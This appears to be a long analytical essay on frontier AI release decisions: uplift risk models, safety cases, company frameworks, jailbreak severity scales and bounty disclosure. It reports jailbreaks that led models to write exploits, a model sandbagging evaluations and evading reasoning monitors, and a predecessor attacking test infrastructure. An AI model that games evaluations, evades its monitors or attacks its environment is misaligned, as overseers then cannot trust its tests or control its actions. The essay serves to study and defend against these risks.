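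The finding of no material uplift in biology can't show that a small increase in the chance of a very harmful outcome is acceptable, because the study's rule for materiality was designed to detect large effects on plans. A difference counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. On a probability scale, a tenth is ten percentage points. The unguarded assistant in the worked example raises even the most persistent attackers' chance of success by only four points, from 1% to 5%, yet it adds 344 expected deaths a year. The study's other measures, such as the accuracy and completeness of each step, might have caught an assistant like this.

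Two panels of experts estimated the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties, and the lower of their two averages was 2.6%. An assessor could use a figure like this for *p*_pre, but it is still expert judgement because nobody carried out the plans.

There is less evidence about skilled attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders can't replicate them. A model that detects such a trial may also perform below its ability, which would make *p*_pre too low.

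Such trials take too long for a company to run one before each release. According to METR, Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The author proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still predict what people can do.

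### Using an uncertain estimate

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is generally more helpful than having no model, but they advise caution when a decision depends heavily on its details. Choosing cautious values for every input would make the model less likely to underestimate risk, but they worry that it could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

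In the worked example, if experts estimate 2 to 10 attempts a year and 1,000 to 100,000 deaths per success, the uplift from the guarded assistant could be anywhere from 4 to 1,980. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires both inputs to be at the end of their range. Cybersecurity analysts handle this kind of uncertainty with Factor Analysis of Information Risk. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, experts give a probability distribution for each factor, and a computer draws from the distributions many times to get a spread of results. Applied here, this would show how often the uplift exceeds 100, which is more informative than a single figure of 99. The spread would still be wrong if the experts were overconfident or all made the same mistake.

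Some results, such as the percentage reduction in risk, are more robust than the total. The safeguards in the example cut the added risk from 344 to 99, a reduction of about 71%. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that percentage, so experts who disagree about both can still agree on it if they accept the success rates and the evasion times. A developer can use the model in this way to choose between two classifiers. Developers can also use it to compare safeguards with defences outside the company. For instance, better hospital preparation that halved the deaths per attack would cut the added risk from 99 to about 50.

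The developer can also work backwards from the limit. In the example, the guarded assistant passes only if there are no more than about 5.05 attempts a year. A terrorism expert can challenge that number without understanding classifiers, and readers can see how narrowly the assistant passes. If credible estimates run to ten attempts, the developer hasn't shown that it meets the limit, which an estimate of 99 without its range would hide.

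No regulator has settled how wide a margin is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, as Jackson and colleagues point out. If a developer publishes its inputs and their ranges, others can at least rerun the calculation with their own inputs.

### Harms that need only a few requests

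In the uplift model, safeguards lower the estimated risk by delaying attackers, and the delay is small when an attacker needs only one or two answers. Suppose a group of biologists is stuck on a single step, and getting the answer past the safeguards takes 8 hours. In a three-month project of 480 working hours, that is a delay of less than 2%. The estimated risk would be almost the same with safeguards as without them, even if they blocked nearly every other request.

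Another difficulty is that the two-week minimum excludes fast attacks from the count. A criminal who gets a working exploit for a widely used program might attack within hours, before the company has time to notice the jailbreak and patch it. Clymer and colleagues leave harms like this as an open question.

An assessor can estimate the chance that at least one person gets the dangerous answer. If 200 people try and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. To bring that down to 1%, the safeguards would have to reduce each person's chance to about 1 in 20,000. If a red team's independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the team would need about 60,000 attempts without a success to support that figure.

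## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release the model

The worked estimate for the public assistant was 99 expected deaths a year, against a limit of 100. The estimate is reliable only if its assumptions are true, including that attackers can't do harm with the assistant by some other route and that the safeguards will stay as they were during the test. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, companies set out and defend such assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

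*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could do the same. The developer writes the safety case before a major decision, and a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it. It then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the board or a regulator.

### The four parts of a safety case

- Objective: the level of safety that the developer claims to have reached. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million. The draft threshold for the public assistant is 10,000 times looser.
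- Argument: a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. The developer also explains how confident it is in each claim.
- Evidence: the test results, red-team reports and expert judgements that support the claims, with an account of how the developer produced them.
- Scope: the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. The sketch leaves room for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

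Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that it is safe. Following every recommended testing practice, or the developer's own frontier safety framework, does not show this by itself. The developer must also explain why the results mean that the risk is low enough. If it argues that the model falls below a capability threshold, it must justify where the threshold is set.

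Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in sectors such as energy and transport had mostly followed fixed design rules to show that their systems were safe. Critics argued that this didn't make companies examine their systems as a whole.

### A claim tree for the public assistant

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. The public assistant has the dangerous capability, so its developer has to base its case on the safeguards instead. Clymer and colleagues make this kind of case for their imaginary company, using a tree of claims. The table simplifies the tree and adds, for each claim, a finding that would defeat it.

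| Claim | Evidence the company offers | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can push risk over the limit only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of the dangerous-capability tests | The assistant gives substantial help by another route, or to trained biologists |
| The harmful requests in the test represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment | Real attackers ask for things that the set leaves out |
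| The red team is at least as able as the attackers | Testers' records, pay, resources and lack of company shares | Ordinary users find a jailbreak faster than the red team did |
| The model behaves in tests as it will after release | An argument that no likely cause of a difference applies | The model recognises tests and hides what it would do elsewhere |
| The uplift model overstates the risk, if anything | Expert assessment | Attempts turn out to be more frequent, or attackers more persistent, than the experts assumed |
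| The company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written procedures and a simulation | A jailbreak stays open for longer, or attackers need only days |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same procedures, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them | The company relaxes the safeguards itself |

In several rows, the evidence is an expert's opinion or the company's own promise. An assessor should ask what the reasons are for each opinion and whether the company has kept similar promises before.

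A company could no longer support the claim about behaviour in tests with the 2025 evidence about what models are able to hide. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. The claim could still hold for the assistant, because Astra was acting under instruction, and Clymer and colleagues also think it unlikely that a model would have goals of its own that led it to help novices make weapons.

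Clymer and colleagues support the claim about reacting in time by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need months to finish an attempt. A company that needs one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access would act in time. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

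In the summary of the case, that month begins when the company sees the risk rising towards the threshold, but in the full version it begins when the company finds the risk already above the threshold. The full version would let the assistant exceed the threshold for up to a month, so only the promise in the summary keeps the risk below it.

Small doubts about separate claims can also add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of four claims: that no other route matters, that the evaluation is conservative, that the company will react in time and that the safeguards will stay in place. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Suppose also that if any claim is false, the assistant adds a 1-in-100 chance of a major attack each year. The 19% chance that at least one claim is false then adds about 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019 to the yearly risk. That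 is nearly twice the draft limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the assistant adds no risk when all four claims are true.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

By the time a developer writes a safety case, it has usually spent heavily on the model and wants to release it. Safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson have warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Buhl and colleagues cite her among critics who believe safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a sound one is so hard to write and review. The tree by Clymer and colleagues is open to this objection, since all the evidence in it favours release.

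The reply is that a company eager to release a model has the same bias without a safety case, and that writing the argument down makes its gaps easier for others to find. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective.

The reply is convincing only if a reviewer has the time and expertise to look for gaps and the decision-maker is willing to act on them. A developer can help by writing down, before the tests begin, which findings would defeat the case for release, and by paying a separate team to look for them. Whether anyone can then stop the release depends on the company's own rules.

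### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision and its new policy

Anthropic warned in February 2025 that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. When it activated them for Claude Opus 4 that May, it said that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but that it considered the safeguards good enough for the ASL-3 standard.

The evidence for the first claim came from the proxy tasks and expert tests described earlier. For the second, Anthropic could use results from attacks on earlier versions of its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. However, one participant found a universal jailbreak against a later version during a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic's case for releasing the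 model therefore also depended on detecting and patching jailbreaks after release.

The standard requires safeguards to be robust to persistent misuse but doesn't specify how many hours of attack they must withstand, so much was left to judgement. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's caution about the model's abilities didn't prevent the release because the company already had safeguards that it considered adequate. Deciding whether to release a dangerous model without such safeguards would have been a harder test of the policy.

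In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

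The argument for this change, as for marginal risk, is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while its rivals continue. But when Anthropic has a close competitor, it is no longer committed to stopping if a safety case fails. An assessor who finds the safeguards inadequate therefore can't assume that Anthropic will hold back the model.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework doesn't set a numerical standard for an adequate case, so the governance body has to decide how much doubt to accept.

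### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are sufficient

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company compiles a Safeguards Report for a model that reaches a High or Critical threshold. The report has to:

- list the ways in which the release could lead to severe harm, with the safeguards against each
- give details of how well those safeguards work
- assess the residual risk
- note any important limitations in the information.

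OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. It must make at least one of these claims for every plausible known route to severe harm. It also sets how each safeguard will be measured and how effective it should be.

The framework no longer uses repeated capability tests on a model with its safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach". A model can score badly on such a test by refusing to answer, even if it would give the answers when jailbroken.

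The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse that decision.

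ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the text for giving no level of assurance for the safeguards and therefore not being much of a commitment. That is a fair objection to the published rule, since two advisory groups could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions without breaking it. If OpenAI published its effectiveness levels before testing, outsiders could at least check the results against them.

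The framework also covers the possibility that a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements, but only if:

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

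These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, because a company can stay slightly ahead of a careless rival and still have weak safeguards. The advisory group's ordinary test also includes the baseline risk from other companies' models, so a rival's release could affect what the group judges sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. In that case, the rule about public acknowledgement might never apply. Either kind of change would weaken a safety case's claim that the safeguards will stay in place.

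OpenAI (2026) has since published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The April 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models in some detail. For Critical models, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

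According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to Astra's possible Critical rating in early August by pausing those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet the company's new security requirements. On 19 August, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

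That post comes closest to stating the missing standard. OpenAI wanted safeguards that would robustly prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and others that would quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. It set no numerical pass mark for either. It published these requirements together with some of the results, so readers can't tell whether the standard came first. Without knowing when OpenAI set the standard, it is also hard to judge whether pausing part of the work satisfied the instruction to halt.

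The evidence on Astra's capabilities is more specific. In the browser test, OpenAI let its experts supervise but not offer ideas, and Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

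An outside security company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to decide whether a few successes were enough, and it chose the stricter rating.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers and other monitoring. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a success rate for attacks on all the layers together, which its first requirement calls for. It leaves further details of the safeguard tests to the system card.

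The argument for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on restricting access to its advanced cyber abilities. The standard version refuses tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the general release would begin with a limited set of organisations and reach paying ChatGPT customers in the following days. Limiting the advanced abilities to a few testers doesn't protect against someone who jailbreaks the standard version, so OpenAI still needs evidence that its public safeguards resist jailbreaks.

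To test whether the model itself would take harmful actions, OpenAI simulated a cyber evaluation in which it could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can stop its actions. But on release day, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

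Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A full safety case would have to explain how much protection the monitors still provide and why that is enough.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* says what the group recommended or who approved the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the group was confident, divided or overruled. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and lets employees request a summary, subject to limits for sensitive information.

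There was also some doubt about who was preparing the evidence. In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety. The company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its process can at least lead to a decision not to release a model.

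The claim about reacting in time, from the tree of claims by Clymer and colleagues, is especially hard to make for Astra because the model can produce a working attack within hours. A month's grace period is far too long, so the safeguards have to stop most attacks as they happen. OpenAI plans to investigate new jailbreaks through a round-the-clock response programme, but a patch can't undo an attack that has already succeeded.

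## Keeping risk below the threshold after release

A developer decides to release a model based on tests of one version of the product by a limited number of people. Soon after release, far more people are trying to get past the safeguards, and the product may have changed. The developer therefore has to keep testing and act before new jailbreaks push the risk over the threshold.

### Why a passed test expires

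Suppose 50 red-teamers test the public assistant before release, and each has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Together they have about a 40% chance of finding one. After release, 100,000 curious users also look for one. Even if each has only a 1-in-10,000 chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Most of these users have no interest in weapons, but as Clymer and colleagues point out, they may share what they find. A novice who could never have discovered the jailbreak can then copy it.

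*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research training programme, and Gleave heads FAR.AI.

A jailbreak can also become more dangerous without becoming easier to find. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on its own inside a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could do far more damage in the second case, so a developer that gives its assistant new tools needs new test results. Risk can also rise if a rival's model supplies a step that the assistant refuses to explain, or if the laboratory work gets easier.

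Better engineering probably won't make safeguards unbreakable. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. Developers can still aim, as OpenAI does, to make each bypass slow to find.

### Three policies and a deadline

The imaginary company in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues follows three policies:

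1. Test before release. The company releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. Keep testing after release. The red team now gets months to look for jailbreaks instead of weeks. It watches social media and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, with as much money as a novice would have.
3. Correct a dangerous deployment within one month. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the company strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

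Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing to a test every few months, because a company that tests occasionally has to guess how well its safeguards are working between tests. A bounty programme could provide continuous testing.

They chose one month arbitrarily, as a stand-in for however long a company conservatively expects to need. Their simulation of a sudden failure, which checks whether a month is short enough, works like this:

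- Imaginary novices begin their attempts at random times. While the safeguards work, each novice's chance of success grows slowly.
- On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and the assistant behaves from then on as if it had no safeguards.
- Novices who are partway through keep the progress they have made and continue at the faster rate. If evading the safeguards doubled the time needed, someone four months into an attempt is where an unguarded user would be after two. From now on, each month of work counts in full.
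- The computer repeats this many times and averages the results to show how the yearly risk changes.

This produced the three-month gap, described earlier, between the jailbreak and the risk crossing the limit.

### When a month is too long

The three months depend on how far below the limit the risk was initially. In the earlier worked example, the guarded assistant added 99 expected deaths a year against a limit of 100, and the unguarded one added 344. If the figure climbed in a straight line from 99 to 344 over the year after the safeguards failed, it would pass 100 in about a day and a half. If it started at 40, it would take about 2.4 months. A one-month response would be fast enough only if the figure started at about 78 or lower. The real curve may well rise more slowly at first, but a developer that releases a model just under its limit has almost no time to respond.

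The company also has to find out about the jailbreak. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the company's month begins when a test reveals the danger. If attackers first share the jailbreak privately for ten weeks, the response comes too late.

A month is also far too long when a jailbreak could lead to harm within days, as with Astra. It can be too long even when the attacker works slowly, if they save the answers. The simulation assumes that novices keep using the assistant as they work, but someone planning a year-long project could ask all their questions in the first week after the jailbreak appears. If the company cut off access three weeks later, that person would already have everything they need. To stop them, the company would have to respond before they finished asking.

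Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies practise their response before release. A drill could show, for instance, whether a company can quickly restrict one group of users or would have to shut out everyone.

### Scoring a new jailbreak

A developer can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because some only unlock things that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

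- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could tell which parts to use.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works for a single vulnerability scores 0.
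- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

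Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with other known weaknesses makes it more dangerous. This rule prevents a company from arguing down an unfavorable level after it has been calculated. But the company could still get a low level by scoring the four axes low, so outsiders need to see the reasons for each score.

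Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In its hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw. The capability gain is high because no other tool can find it. If someone does the same with a present-day model, the output is identical but the capability gain drops to zero, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

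This score is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it has the same weakness as marginal risk measured against a moving baseline. An unpatched jailbreak's score can drop to zero just because rivals have released equally capable models. A developer should therefore report the original score, with its date, alongside the new one.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm whether Anthropic helped write the framework.

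| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Attacks similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Lowest breadth or scope | Works for a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted |
| Easiest to use | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with AI | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
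| Hardest to find | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure |
| Scores | Up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 for each of four components |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other factors, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. For example, an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic, since criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that developers should still respond to a jailbreak that scores 0, but with ordinary measures such as enforcing the platform's policies.

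Tom's Hardware's description of the framework leaves it unclear how to score a complete jailbreak of a weak model. The model would behave as if it had no safeguards, which suggests a capability gain of 3, but it would offer nothing beyond existing tools, which suggests 0. The Forum may resolve such cases as it revises the text. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. The Forum advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

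Neither scale would work unchanged for the public assistant. One criterion in Anthropic's scale is whether a jailbreak helps cybersecurity experts and not only novices, but the main biological worry is that a novice could do what previously took an expert. A biological version would have to give high scores to jailbreaks that give novices this ability.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over one reported jailbreak had already taken a major model offline. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

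On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related but more capable model. The Free Press Journal reported that the order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

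The government treated the jailbreak as a matter of national security. If someone can jailbreak a frontier model into finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, criminals and hostile states might do so too. On that view, it made sense to stop access before investigating, because attackers could have used the jailbreak during the investigation.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It later called the reported behaviour a borderline case of routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstrations. An attacker would therefore have gained little from using Fable 5 instead.

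Both sides could be right about the facts they stressed. Fable 5 had produced exploit code that its classifiers were supposed to block under the cyber-use categories Anthropic later published, so the safeguards failed even if the code gave no uplift. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this output added little, but an assessor would want to know whether those models had to find the flaws themselves or received hints about where to look.

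The comparison also wouldn't show whether the jailbreak unlocked Fable 5's most advanced abilities. If it did, attackers might have gained a great deal from it. To find out, testers would have had to try the jailbreak on harder tasks that the weaker models couldn't complete.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

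Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, checked that result independently. The result shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but not how well the classifier handles other techniques. The classifier also blocked some legitimate use. Resilient Cyber reports that its writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the classifier blocked him and switched him to an older model.

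### What an agreed scale would have settled

If the government and Anthropic had already agreed on a scale like CJS, they would at least have known to compare Fable 5 with other widely available models and existing security tools on the same tasks. If those had done equally well, the capability gain would have been 0 and the jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0. If Fable 5 had done much better, Anthropic could not have dismissed the finding as narrow, because breadth is only one of the scale's four axes.

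They could still have disagreed about how far to test the technique beyond the Amazon demonstration, and about who should do the scoring. Anthropic published its scale after the dispute, and the scale's deciding factor is uplift over other models, which was the company's main argument. The scale may still be right, but this is a good reason to have someone else apply it. FAR.AI's later tests, announced at the end of July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but they can't establish what the June version would have allowed.

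For the scale to support a deadline like the one in Clymer and colleagues' third policy, the government and the company would also have to agree in advance on a response time for each level. Otherwise, they could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to patch it within a week or withdraw the model that afternoon.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired the jailbreak scales, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies have used it for nearly two decades, and US federal agencies used to set their repair deadlines largely by its scores. But the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced the deadlines with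 a decision process that accounts for more of this context. A developer should likewise combine a jailbreak's score with evidence of misuse and with what the model can do in each product.

### Getting people to report jailbreaks

These measures don't help if the developer never hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and accept the company's grading against a rubric they can't see. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

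Anthropic set up a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected developers and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider biological jailbreaks hardly less serious, so they suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it came under outside pressure over them.

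Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. SpaceXAI asks people to report jailbreaks by emailing its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

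Some secrecy is justified because attackers could use a jailbreak that a researcher publishes before the developer has fixed it. But a permanent ban on disclosure also prevents researchers from warning governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness. It also makes the bounty a worse test, because if skilled people refuse to sign the NDA, a month without reports may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the best testers stayed away. Some potential participants in OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5 objected to the NDA for similar reasons. An assessor should ask how many people took part in a bounty, how skilled they were and how long they tried.

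Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and could alert governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the rubric for severe jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm. Some bounties last only a month or two, so they can't provide the continuous testing in Clymer and colleagues' second policy.
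- Regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with other developers.

Researchers also need legal protection, since looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use. The safe-harbour promises that companies make to people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Developers also have a legal reason not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

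In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports from anyone it had vetted, grade them on one scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help researchers publish their findings and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the reporting of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but the tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

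A clearinghouse would also have risks. It would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models, which would make it a valuable target for thieves, and some developers would take longer than others to fix a shared weakness. It should therefore not publish the prompts themselves, but it could safely publish how often people find severe jailbreaks in each model and how long each developer takes to fix them. An assessor could then check whether a company that promises to respond within a month usually does.

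## Models whose safeguards can be removed, and models that act outside their instructions

Patches, bans and bounty programmes work only while the developer controls the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can then download and alter the model. Tests of safeguards against outside users also don't cover the danger that a model may take harmful actions nobody asked for.

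### Why open weights change the test

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that runs on someone else's computer. It can't ban accounts or monitor logs, and if it publishes a patched version, people can keep the old one. Users can leave out classifiers because they are separate programs. Refusals are built into the model, but further training can undo them.

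In the uplift model, safeguards reduce risk by delaying each attacker. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy, so everyone else faces almost no delay. If the developer of the public assistant published its weights, the estimate would probably be close to the 344 added deaths a year calculated without safeguards, rather than the 99 calculated with them.

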